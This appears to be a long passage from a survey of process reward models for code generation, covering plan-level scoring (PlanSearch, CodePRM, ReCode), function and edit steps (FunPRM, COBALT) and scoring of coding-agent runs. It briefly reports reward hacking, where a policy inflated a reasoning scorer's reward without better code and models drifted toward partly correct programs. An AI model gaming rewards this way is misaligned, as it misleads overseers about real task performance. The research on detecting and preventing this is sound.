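These steps follow the order of the reasoning, and a reader can check each one against the specification and the steps above it. If step 2 left out the position past the end, it would be wrong for [1, 3] and x = 5, regardless of the later steps. Step 2 also states the loop invariant in ordinary words, and a judge needs that invariant to assess the line `hi = len(a) - 1`.

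But Python can't run a plan step like "halve the range", so researchers test it by having a model write code from it. The result then depends on that model as well as the plan. Plan steps can also be too coarse to expose a bug. "Use binary search" is a correct step, and both of the mixed, buggy versions follow it.

### Searching over ideas

In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) tested how much having the right idea helps a model solve a coding problem. GPT-4o made 1,000 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem, and a model summarised the passing programs in words. GPT-4o-mini then tried the problems with these summaries in its prompt. Even a ten-token summary raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate significantly, and longer summaries helped more.

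In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, five for each of 75 problems that it solved only some of the time, and then wrote 25 programs from each plan. The success rates of individual plans moved towards 0% or 100%, so the plan largely determined whether this coder's programs succeeded. That would make plan steps easier to label by sampling. With eight samples, the estimated success rate is typically off by 8 percentage points if the true rate is 95%, less than half the error if the true rate is 50%. But a plan that always fails may still be sound, because this coder may be unable to carry it out.

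The group's search method, PlanSearch, asks a model for three to six observations about a problem and combines them singly and in pairs. The model derives further observations from each combination, turns the results into plans, and writes code from the plans. For each plan it also writes an alternative on the assumption that the first is wrong. This table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

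| Model | One program | Any of 200 programs, ordinary sampling | Any of 200 programs, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

The last two columns count a problem as solved if any of the 200 programs passes, so someone still has to find the right one. PlanSearch often lowered the chance that a single program was correct, because it spreads the attempts over more ideas. PlanSearch's gain was almost zero for o1-mini, which already reasons at length before answering, and current reasoning models would probably gain little.

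*RethinkMCTS* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search to search over plan steps, called "thoughts". The search grows a tree of options and returns most often to branches that have scored well, while still trying neglected ones. At each thought, a model writes a complete program from the plan so far. The reward for that thought is the program's pass rate on the public tests, which the solver can see. If the program passes them all, the model adds its own estimate of whether the code is right.

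If the program fails, a tool traces the variables through each block of code, and the model uses this report to rewrite the latest thought. It doesn't revise earlier thoughts because each has already had a chance to be revised, and changing one would invalidate the rewards collected below it. The method raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 on HumanEval from 87.2% to 94.5%, a gain of 12 problems. However, it always attributes the failure to the latest thought, which can't be right every time.

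### How CodePRM labels a thought

Much the same group then trained a scorer to decide which thought to blame. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, built the training data with a tree search of the same kind. The root of the tree is the problem, each branch adds a thought, and at various points a model completes the chain of thoughts and writes a program. The researchers run each program on tests and pass the result back up the tree, so that a thought's label is the average over all the programs that came from it:

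$$\hat r(s) = \frac{1}{|C_s|}\sum_{c \in C_s} q(c)$$

Here $C_s$ is the set of programs written below the thought that ends prefix $s$, and $q(c)$ is the share of the private tests that program $c$ passes.

In the paper's diagram, six programs pass 96%, 86%, 100%, 52%, 0% and 10% of their tests. A thought above all six is labeled with their average, 0.57, and a thought above only the last three gets 0.21. A thought above the first three would get 0.94. Averaging lowers the parent's label because of failures in one branch, but comparing the branches shows where things went wrong.

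A mathematical PRM would take the problem and the thoughts as input. CodePRM also takes the program written from the thoughts and its results on the public tests, including error information for any failures. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on data from 600 APPS problems to predict the labels from these inputs. Their benchmarks don't separate public from private tests, so they split each problem's tests in half. CodePRM receives results from one half, and the other half determines the labels and final marks.

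At inference, CodePRM is used in a loop called Generate-Verify-Refine. A model generates thoughts and programs, and CodePRM scores the thoughts behind any program that fails a public test. The model then rewrites the thoughts that score at or below a threshold, such as 0.5. The scores can also rank finished candidates in best-of-N selection.

### Scoring with and without test results

Li and colleagues also trained a PRM as is done for mathematics, with 0/1 labels and without the code and test report as input. In best-of-N selection on APPS, it did no better than a scorer that gave random rewards. An untrained Qwen model also did poorly. Because the mathematics-style PRM differed from CodePRM in both input and labels, this comparison alone can't show which difference mattered. But a separate test found that the type of label made little difference to pass@1, so the missing test report is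 the likelier cause.

They then compared CodePRM with published scorers. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 chains of four thoughts for each problem, with a program for each chain, and each scorer picked one. With 100 problems at each level, these pass@1 figures are also numbers of problems:

| Scorer | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 37 | 37 | 21 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 38 | 37 | 21 |
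| Skywork-PRM-7B | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| CodePRM (7B) | 54 | 52 | 23 |

CodePRM leads by 16 or 17 points on introductory problems, but it was the only method given the results of half the tests. A script that picked whichever program passed the most public tests would have had the same advantage without any model, and the paper doesn't report such a best-of-N baseline. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from judging thoughts and how much from reading test results.

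The comparison with RethinkMCTS is fairer, because that method also uses the public tests. CodePRM in its full search loop beat it in all twelve comparisons, by 1 to 8 problems in 100. The comparisons covered two models on two datasets, APPS and Codeforces contest problems, with three difficulty levels in each. This is decent evidence that a trained scorer adds something beyond the tests, though the benefit looks much smaller than the best-of-16 table suggests.

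The group also tried GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, as the scorer in the loop, and measured the average share of private tests passed. When the loop rewrote every thought below the threshold, GPT-4o-mini reached 77.6% on interview problems and CodePRM reached 76.3%. On competition problems, CodePRM reached 48.2% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%, so on this measure the specialised training helped mainly on the hardest problems.

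Li and colleagues prefer pass rates to 0/1 labels because 0/1 labels give no credit to thoughts that lead to nearly correct programs. If every program from a thought passes more than 90% of its tests but none passes them all, the thought is labeled 0, although the idea may be sound. In their comparison, pass-rate labels led to programs that passed more tests on average, while pass@1 stayed about the same.

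That result makes sense because a pass rate gives partial credit. Suppose two programs from one thought each pass 90% of the tests, and two from another pass 100% and 80%. Both thoughts score 0.9, but only the second has produced a correct program. A program that passes 90% of its tests may have one small bug, or it may rest on a wrong idea that happens to work for most inputs.

### Whether CodePRM judges unfinished work

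Zhang and colleagues don't count CodePRM as a process reward model because it needs test results. One can reply that CodePRM evaluates an unfinished plan, not an unfinished program. After two thoughts, a model can write a whole program from them, and Python can run it. The test report is then evidence about the two-thought plan, even though more thoughts may follow. This works like a sampled label with a single completion, except that a trained model interprets the result. Plans also have an advantage over lines here, since a coder can turn a plan of any length into a complete program without treating its early choices as fixed text.

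An ordinary PRM can reject a bad prefix before the model generates the rest, but CodePRM has to wait for a finished program and a test run. It also needs tests at inference time. Zhang and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison partly because some benchmarks' problem statements don't include tests, and partly because repeatedly generating and running code takes a lot of compute.

The reply also doesn't apply to the best-of-16 result. Every candidate there had its four thoughts and its final program, and the scorer's input included that program's results on the public tests. CodePRM was therefore scoring finished work, and its thought scores distributed a known outcome over the plan. ORPS, a system that asks a chat model for step scores, also gives the model the results of running the code.

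### Blame between plan and code

Even with a complete program and perfect tests, the label on a plan step depends on two things, the plan and the code. The binary search shows how they can come apart:

| Plan | Code | Tests | Label on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, as in the three steps above | Follows the plan | Pass | Good |
| Sound | Sets `hi = len(a) - 1` and loops while `lo < hi` | Fail | Bad, though the coder made the mistake |
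| "Search the list efficiently" | A strong coder writes a correct binary search | Pass | Good, though the plan added nothing |
| Leaves out the position past the end | The coder writes `hi = len(a)` out of habit | Pass | Good, though the plan is wrong |

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, call this the "Reasoning-Implementation Gap", and their data give some idea of its size. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote 44,000 solutions to LiveCodeBench problems, each with its reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the reasoning was flawless and whether the code followed it. The group dropped the outputs whose code didn't match the reasoning, which were about a quarter of the total, and ran the tests on the rest:

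| Reasoning, according to the judge | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 | 27% |
| Flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 | 23% |

Fan and colleagues cite this as evidence that good reasoning and correct code go together. With 33,146 outputs, the association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. More than 60% of the programs that passed came from reasoning that the judge had marked as flawed. Of the programs that the judge marked as having flawless reasoning and faithful code, 73% failed, though most should have passed if those judgments were right. The judge agreed with human checkers on 91 of 100 sampled cases, so either small coding slips are very common or people and models both overlook errors in plans.

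This seems to clash with the PlanSearch experiment, in which the plan nearly determined the outcome. Both findings can be true if the outcome depends on details of the plan that a reader doesn't recognise as important. A plan to "keep a range of positions in the list" looks fine, but it will lead the same coder to the same bug nearly every time. That would also explain why, in the CodePRM experiments, a scorer that read only the thoughts did no better than chance but improved once it was given test results.

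Fan and colleagues measured more directly how hard it is to judge plans. They collected 219 pairs of reasoning texts for LiveCodeBench problems, each with one sound and one flawed text, and checked them by hand. DeepSeek-V3 picked the sound text 66.9% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Sampling several programs from each plan averages out a coder's random errors, but not its consistent biases or limited ability. A plan that requires an unusual data structure may fail with a small coder and pass with a large one. Using several coders would help. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025), which alternates plans and executions, labelled its code data with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, though it did so to get a wider variety of right and wrong attempts. One could also compare each plan's pass rate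 with the coder's pass rate without a plan. A vague plan such as "Search the list efficiently" would then get no credit, because the coder does just as well without it.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the code passes

ReCode avoids the coder altogether when it makes its labels. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes the reasoning for a problem and then rewrites it, either improving it or introducing a flaw such as a factual error or a missing step. A smaller model learns to prefer the better text in each pair. If it gives the texts scores $s_a$ and $s_b$, and $a$ is meant to be the better one, the training loss is

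$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

which shrinks as $s_a$ rises above $s_b$. These labels resemble the mutation labels that Ye and colleagues made for lines, except that no test run confirms that the altered text is worse. They are also coarser than CodePRM's, since the scorer gives one mark to the whole of the reasoning. ReCode therefore treats the entire plan as one step.

The group used this scorer in reinforcement learning with the following reward:

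$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1] \cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The first term is 1 if the answer has the required layout. The second term and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ are both 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. If the layout is correct, a failing program gets 1 however good its reasoning is, while a passing program gets 2.3 with a reasoning score of 0.3 and 2.9 with a score of 0.9.

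When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score to the reward without this condition, the score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps while the code stopped improving. The policy exploited the scorer because, on a problem it can't solve, the easiest way to increase this reward is to write a better-sounding plan. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also gave worse results than the strict condition.

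Trained with the full method, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 58.5% across several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after training on format and test results alone and 50.4% before either kind of training. On LiveCodeBench, the full method improved on outcome-only training by 9.8 points on easy problems and 5.7 on medium ones, but not on hard ones. The answers were about 23% shorter, so the model didn't earn its reasoning reward by padding them, as Dai and colleagues' policy had done by adding extra lines.

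Dai and colleagues did the opposite and gave their line scores the most weight when a program failed. ReCode's scorer gives no guidance on failed programs. A policy that fails a problem every time therefore learns nothing from the scorer, and a sound plan with a coding error earns no more than a bad plan. In the ReCode group's own sample, 73% of the outputs with flawless reasoning would have earned no reward for that reasoning.

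ReCode can distinguish between correct programs. Its training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem, so it can't learn from the test results if all of them pass. In that case, the reasoning score favours the answers with better plans. This is close to the original purpose of process supervision in mathematics, which was to discourage bad reasoning behind right answers. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* lists the method under another name, Posterior-GRPO.

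### Scorers from mathematics

A scorer trained on mathematics might be able to judge plan steps if they resemble the steps of a mathematical solution. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026) that it could. They trained one PRM on mathematical solutions and another on answers to programming problems, both starting from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each PRM then chose among eight answers to a problem, or four for the reasoning model QwQ.

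In this table, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of the older benchmarks with more tests, and BigCodeBench has tasks that call a wide range of library functions:

| Answers by | Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 81.1% | 72.2% | 14.2% | 49.0% |
| | Mathematics PRM | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| | Code PRM | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |
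| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | 82.9% | 77.0% | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| | Mathematics PRM | 91.5% | 78.8% | 30.3% | 60.1% |
| | Code PRM | 89.0% | 78.4% | 29.7% | 60.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | None | 84.8% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 54.3% |
| | Mathematics PRM | 89.6% | 76.2% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| | Code PRM | 86.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

The mathematics PRM did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the code PRM in two, and they tied in the other two.

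Chen and colleagues score each step of the generated answer, which contains reasoning followed by code. They don't define where one step ends and the next begins, or say whether the program counts as one step or several. Their scorers read the problem and the steps so far, but no test results. The first version of the paper, from 2025, lists two ways to combine the scores, taking either the last step's score or the lowest. If Chen and colleagues took the last score, the scorer had already read the finished program, so the figures would mostly measure how well a large model can judge complete code by reading it.

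In both the study and CodePRM, training a scorer on programming problems did not help unless the scorer also had results from running the program. Chen's code PRM did no better than the mathematics PRM, and the scorer that Li and colleagues trained without test results did no better than chance.

Chen's experiments and the CodePRM experiments conflict on whether a scorer that only reads can choose better programs. In most cases, choosing programs with Chen's scorers gave results several points better than no selection. The conflict is likely due in part to size, since Chen's scorers have 72 billion parameters and those in the CodePRM experiments had at most 7 billion. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics rose with the size of the scorer, quickly at first and then more slowly. CodePRM's chains also have only four short thoughts, which give a scorer much less to read than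 a full written solution. Skywork's scorers may have had a further handicap in the CodePRM experiments because they had to judge thoughts, while Zhang and colleagues describe them as treating each line of code as a step. Nobody has settled the matter by giving a 72-billion-parameter scorer the CodePRM thoughts without the test results.

To see what the scorers reward, Chen and colleagues also compared the patterns of activity that answers produce inside a reference model. The answers that the mathematics PRM chose in the two subjects were more alike than unselected ones, with a similarity of 30.95 against 26.75. In one example, passages where the model reconsidered its own work got higher scores. Rechecking probably makes programs more reliable, but a scorer could learn from mathematics to reward it without being able to tell whether a particular plan step is true.

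## Experiments that score functions, edits and drafts

Python can't run a plan step, so some researchers use units of code that give them something to run. A programmer can test a finished function separately, an edit to a working program usually produces another program, and a complete draft runs even if it is wrong.

### What a function offers a judge

Suppose that a model has to count how many values in a sorted list of whole numbers lie between two limits, and that it uses the binary search as a helper:

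```python
def count_between(a, low, high):
    """Count the values from low to high in the sorted list a."""
    return first_at_least(a, high + 1) - first_at_least(a, low)

def first_at_least(a, x):
    """Return the first position in sorted a whose value is at least x."""
    # the binary search goes here
```

The text in triple quotes is a docstring, a description for readers that doesn't change what the code does. It gives a judge a local specification, covering only this function. For the list [1, 3] and x = 2, `first_at_least` should return 1, and a judge can test that without reading `count_between`. Treating the whole search as one step also removes the problem with `hi = len(a) - 1`, because no other function depends on which of the two correct versions the search uses.

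A judge can test `count_between` before the helper exists by replacing the helper with a stub that returns prepared answers. For [1, 3] and limits 2 and 5, the stub returns 2 when x is 6 and 1 when x is 2. The difference is 1, which is correct because only 3 lies between the limits.

Testing functions separately can still miss errors where one function relies on another. The docstring of `first_at_least` doesn't specify what to return when no value is large enough. The stub returned 2, the length of the list, but a model might reasonably write a helper that returns −1 in that case. The helper satisfies its docstring and `count_between` passes its test with the stub, but together they compute −1 − 1 and return a count of −2. A fuller docstring would prevent this error, but ordinary language nearly always leaves some case open, and finding that case requires testing both functions together.

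### A prompt that asks for functions

Models often answer a contest problem with one long block of code. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to write separate functions with docstrings instead, the high-level function first and the helpers after it, so that each function can count as one step. In one example, `main` chooses a shortest-path algorithm, and two other functions carry out the algorithm and build the graph it needs. The same group developed the method further in *FunPRM*.

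When `main` comes first, the opening step reads like a plan but can't run, because it calls helpers that don't exist yet. Their docstrings are missing too, so a judge who wants to write stubs has to guess the specifications from their names. If the helpers came first, a judge could test each function as it appeared but wouldn't know what the helpers were for.

A program in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows the dependence. The task is to decide whether a list B can be obtained from a longer list A in at least two ways by deleting elements. In `main`, the program calls a helper to find the earliest match and prints "No" if the helper returns None. The code written up to that point doesn't determine whether the helper will return None when there is no match. It could just as well return an empty list, and then `main` would carry on and crash. The docstring of another helper, which finds the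 latest match, assumes that a match exists. If a caller skipped the check in `main`, this helper would return negative positions without any error.

Sampled labels avoid this problem because the model that completes the program can read `main` and write helpers to suit it. A PRM trained on these labels only has to predict whether the model will do so. However, an interface error lowers the label of whichever function comes later in the text. If `count_between` comes first, a helper that returns −1 gets the low label, and if the helper comes first, `count_between` gets it.

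### Correcting the sampled labels

Three models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote FunPRM's training programs, but Qwen alone wrote the completions that determine the labels. It solves only 4.9% of the hard problems in FunPRM's main LiveCodeBench test set. If o4-mini wrote a sound `main` for a problem that hard, Qwen would probably fail to finish the program, and the sound `main` would get a label close to 0.

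The group corrects the labels with evidence from finished programs, whose tests give a more reliable result. Let $\hat r_i$ be the sampled label of unfinished program $i$. The method adds a learned correction $\delta_i$ and keeps the sum between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde r_i = \min(1, \max(0, \hat r_i + \delta_i))$$

It then adjusts the corrections in a loop. First, the PRM takes one training step on the corrected labels. Next, the method measures how well the updated PRM predicts the test results of finished programs. Finally, it changes each $\delta_i$ in the direction that would have made those predictions better. In symbols, if $\phi$ stands for the PRM's parameters, $\eta$ for the size of the training step and $L$ for the prediction error, the method looks for

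$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f_{\hat\phi}(\text{finished programs}),\ \text{test results}\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \hat\phi = \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L\big(f_\phi(\text{unfinished programs}),\ \tilde r\big)$$

The loop raises low labels on sound opening functions if those labels make the PRM underrate finished programs that pass. But it never checks an unfinished program, so the corrected labels are those that help the PRM judge finished programs, and they may not be the true labels.

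The PRM's prompt also doesn't match the labels it learns from. The prompt asks for a plus sign if the code so far is correct and a minus sign if there is any error, and the score is the probability of the plus sign relative to both. But the labels start out as the share of completions that pass. The prompt therefore treats a good step as one that is correct so far, while the labels treat it as one that is likely to lead to a passing program, and these two meanings also differ in mathematics.

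### Results on LiveCodeBench

In the group's main comparison, o4-mini wrote eight candidate programs for each of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, and several scorers each chose one. Self-Certainty, one of the rivals, needs no trained scorer and picks the program whose tokens the model was most certain about. The last column gives the number of problems that each percentage corresponds to:

| Selection method | Pass@1 | Problems solved |
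|---|---|---|
| None (o4-mini alone) | 77.1% | 101 |
| Self-Certainty | 77.3% | about 101 |
| Skywork-PRM, which scores lines | 78.1% | about 102 |
| ORM | 79.4% | 104 |
| FunPRM without function steps | 80.1% | 105 |
| FunPRM without label correction | 80.2% | 105 |
| FunPRM | 80.9% | 106 |

FunPRM solves five more problems than o4-mini alone. The version without function steps, which is effectively an outcome reward model because it scores only whole programs, already solves four of those five. Function steps and label correction each add one problem, which is too little to show that either helps.

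DreamPRM-Code had reported the same scores of 79.4% for the ORM, 80.2% for the uncorrected PRM and 80.9% for the full method, and the same scores at each difficulty level. It used four candidates per problem and a 3-billion-parameter scorer, while the later paper used eight candidates and a 7-billion-parameter scorer. These changes would normally affect which candidates are selected for at least some problems, and the later paper doesn't explain why the scores are identical.

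The evidence from weaker models is somewhat better, because the test set has 454 problems and the gaps are wider:

| Model that wrote the programs | No selection | ORM | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 33.1% | 35.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 28.4% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.9% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.6% |

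FunPRM came first for all four models here and again on 340 BigCodeBench problems. On LiveCodeBench, it led the next-best method by two to nine problems. The group ran the version without function steps only on the 131 problems, so we can't tell from these results how much of the lead comes from the steps.

The results also do not show that functions make better steps than lines, because FunPRM and Skywork-PRM differ in more than the unit they treat as a step. Another group built Skywork-PRM, a published scorer for both mathematics and code, on a general Qwen model with different training data. FunPRM starts from a Qwen model specialised in code, trains on earlier LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench problems, and adds label correction. Zhang and colleagues credit the label correction for FunPRM's lead over Skywork-PRM. To isolate the effect of the unit, they would have had to train FunPRM a second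 time with lines as steps.

FunPRM ranks programs by the mean of their step scores, which can hide a late error. Suppose one program's three functions score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and another's score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first has the higher mean, 0.53, although its last score, which covers the complete program, is only 0.1. Wang and colleagues found that the score of the last line works well on its own, which suggests giving more weight to the final step.

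### Problems solved in one function

On average, o4-mini wrote more functions for harder problems, but it solved some hard ones with just one. A single-function solution has no intermediate steps, and the mean of its one score is the score of the finished program, so FunPRM behaves exactly like an ORM. FunPRM also reports gains on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where most solutions are single functions, so those gains must come mainly from scoring whole programs.

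For example, both mixed versions of the binary search are ten lines long and fit in one function, so a correct label on the function would be "wrong" and would not identify the third line or the loop. Asking for more functions wouldn't help much, because a function such as `starting_position(a)` would raise the same question of whether to return `len(a)` or `len(a) - 1`.

Three graduate-level researchers compared FunPRM's function-based programs with ordinary ones on 200 problems, half where both programs were correct and half where both were wrong. They generally preferred FunPRM's, finding the correct programs more readable and the wrong ones easier to fix or reuse. Readability matters for process supervision by people, who have to understand a step before they can judge it.

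### Edits and the tests they change

An edit turns one program into another, and if both run, a script can label the edit without a PRM. If $P$ is the share of tests that a program passes, the label of an edit is

$$P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

The binary search that returned 1 for [1, 3] and x = 5 can be tested on that case, on the same list with x = 2 and x = 1, and on an empty list. It passes three of the four tests. Changing the third line to `hi = len(a)` makes it pass all four, so this edit gets the label +0.25 without anyone having to decide whether the original third line was right.

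Treating edits as steps also solves the problem of omissions, such as the missing `count = 0` in the averaging program. Inserting that line above the loop is then a step that can be labeled as helpful. A model can also write code in an order closer to that of the programmers Rist studied.

Models need training to write new programs this way. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) introduces LintSeq, a method that creates training data by turning existing programs into sequences of edits. It works on any code for which a linter exists, a tool that looks for errors without running the program. The model learns to imitate these sequences, in which a special marker separates the edits. Putting the same marker in a prompt later makes the model write a new program as edits. LintSeq doesn't label the edits, but it shows that steps can be designed to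 be edits. A linter can't check whether an unfinished program does anything useful, and the edits made before the first working version may all leave the pass rate at 0.

### Edits that depend on later edits

Suppose that a programmer renames `first_at_least` to `lower_bound`. All the tests call `count_between`, which uses the function. One edit changes the definition and another changes the two calls:

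| Edit | Tests passed before | Tests passed after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the definition | 100% | 0% | −1 |
| Rename the calls | 0% | 100% | +1 |

The first edit is fine as long as the second follows. In either order, the edit made first gets a negative label and the edit made second gets a positive one. The labels add up to 0, which is the right total for a change that leaves the program's behaviour alone, but a method that rewards each edit separately would teach a model never to start such a change.

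The pass rate can also dip during a correct repair. The mixed binary search also becomes correct if its loop changes to `while lo <= hi` and its last update to `hi = mid - 1`. The first edit alone makes it run forever on two of the four tests, so the pass rate falls from 75% to 50%. The second edit brings it to 100%. The edits are therefore labeled −0.25 and +0.5, although both are part of one correct repair.

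Treating the two edits as one step would remove the dip, but a judge who has seen only the first can't know that a second is coming. A careful programmer can also avoid the dip by adding `lower_bound` as a second name for the function, changing the calls, and then deleting the old name, so that the tests pass throughout. All three edits then get the label 0, which no longer discourages the rename but doesn't reward it either.

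### Rewarding improvement over earlier attempts

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward for improvement. A model writes a program, sees one public test that it failed, writes another program, and so on. Every turn produces a complete program, so a model can finish a rename within one turn and no half-finished edit has to run.

The group first has a reference model produce sequences of up to three attempts, keeps those with at least one correct attempt, and cuts them at each turn. The model in training then gets the problem with some earlier attempts and their feedback, writes only the next program, and receives its reward immediately.

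Chen's group justifies rewarding each turn separately by one-step recoverability, which means that a bad attempt can do only limited damage because a good model can still write a correct program on the next turn. This resembles the loophole in Python that lets a second definition of a function replace a faulty first one. Any history of failed attempts can still be completed correctly, so completability doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, and the reward has to come from the tests that each attempt passes. The group acknowledges that a weak model, or one that has misread the problem, may not recover in one turn.

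The reward has three parts. The largest depends on the share of tests passed. A program earns 1 for passing all of them, 0.2 for at least half, 0 for fewer than half and −0.1 for none. The improvement part compares the new program with the best earlier one:

$$R_{\text{improve}} = 0.1\,\Big(P_t - \max_{t' < t} P_{t'}\Big)$$

Here $P_t$ is the share of tests that the program at turn $t$ passes. If earlier attempts passed 40% and 70%, a new one that passes 60% gets −0.01, and one that passes everything gets +0.03. The reward compares each attempt with the best earlier one, so a model earns nothing for restoring a program it broke a turn before. The last part penalises badly formatted answers and gives a small bonus for longer reasoning.

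The steps from 1 to −0.1 are coarser than a raw pass rate, but Chen and colleagues warn against using the raw pass rate because models trained on it in preliminary runs learned to keep writing partly correct programs. Suppose a model can keep a program that passes 70% of the tests or try a new algorithm that is equally likely to pass all of them or none. Under the raw pass rate, keeping the program gives a reward of 0.7 and trying the new algorithm gives 0.5 on average. Under the stepped reward, the values are 0.2 and 0.45. The edit label defined above also uses raw pass rates, which is a reason to give it a low weight, as COBALT does with its factor of 0.1.

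After eight turns, COBALT raised Qwen3 8B's score on 175 LiveCodeBench problems from 32.3% to 38.5%, and that of a distilled DeepSeek model of the same size from 22.7% to 31.7%. The paper doesn't report a run without the improvement part, so its contribution is unknown.

Faulty tests can also produce wrong labels for edits. To see how models respond to wrong feedback, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests on each of 184 problems. In one example, a model's first program was correct. After seeing it fail one of the altered tests, the model changed the program to pass that test, and the new program failed most of the hidden tests. Judged only by the test the model had been shown, the edit was an improvement. All six models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost accuracy over the turns.

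Qwen3 8B trained with COBALT fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. When its training also included examples with false feedback, the model finished at 50.5%, but it did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, probably because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

### Scoring the work of coding agents

Coding agents are models that work on real software projects by reading files, running commands and editing code, often over dozens of steps. Several systems published in 2026 judge an agent's whole run after it has ended, even when they focus on the process, though edit labels would seem to suit these agents well.

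*SWE-TRACE* (2026) deliberately scores whole runs instead of individual steps. Its PRM rates a finished run on a list of criteria, and the score is a weighted sum of the ratings. The paper explains that its training data consists of preferences between whole runs and has no labels for steps. The score can still separate two failed runs, for example by favouring the one that came closer to the faulty part of the code. Because the PRM reads the complete run, it also sees both halves of a rename.

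*Orchard* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model that grades an agent's entire run on seven dimensions, as independently as possible of whether the tests passed. One dimension concerns the patch and six concern how well the agent checked its own work. An error message doesn't lower the grade by itself, since errors are normal while an agent explores, but ignoring or misreading one does. This rule avoids the problem of the dip in pass rates by judging how the agent responds to a failure, which the agent controls.

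*AgentLens* (2026) studies lucky passes, in which an agent reaches a working patch through a poor process. It scores runs by fixed rules and compares each one with reference paths built from several successful runs. Its aim is close to the original purpose of process supervision in mathematics, but a sound approach could look poor if none of the reference runs took it.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) gives partial credit for sequences of actions that people specify in advance. One specification rewards an agent for alternating edits with tests. Another rewards going straight from edits to submission and penalises testing in between, so the same test run earns credit under the first and loses it under the second. The paper calls its point values relatively arbitrary and does not train a model on them.

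Steps can also be much larger. In the benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026), one step is a complete engineering request with a budget of several hours, and the reference solutions run to tens of thousands of lines. Each step starts from the code the agent wrote for earlier requests and has its own tests, which supervise only its outcome. An awkward design could pass the tests for one request and make a later one much harder, so how good even a step this large is can depend on what follows.

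Some agents write a small program for every step and run it immediately. *CodeTool* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks that require calling outside services, such as a film database. At each step the model writes several candidate programs, and the system chooses the one with the highest total of two rewards. One reward is 1 if the code runs and its request is valid, and 0 otherwise. The other comes from a PRM trained on sampled labels, with a penalty for long paths.

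A request for the wrong film runs without error, so Lu and colleagues needed to predict eventual success even though every step could be run. *Write, Execute, Assess* divides the work between execution and prediction in the same way.

### Whole drafts as steps

The largest unit of code for a single problem is the complete program. In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a system called ORPS, in which each step consists of reasoning, writing a full program, running it and criticising the result. The same model writes the programs and the criticism. Since each draft is complete, ORPS never has to score unfinished code, and a later draft can use a different algorithm from an earlier one.

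The search keeps the three best drafts at each stage, generates 20 new candidates from each and repeats this for up to five rounds. It ranks a draft by the average of two numbers:

$$q_t = 0.5\,\rho_t + 0.5\,\omega_t$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the model's own rating of the draft given the test results, and $\omega_t$ combines the share of tests passed with measurements such as running time and code length. The model usually writes the tests too.

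Yu and colleagues compared ORPS on the 162 LBPP problems with best-of-N selection based on test results. Both used tests written by the model:

| Model | One attempt | Best-of-N | ORPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 46.9% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 32.7% | 49.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.1% | 53.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

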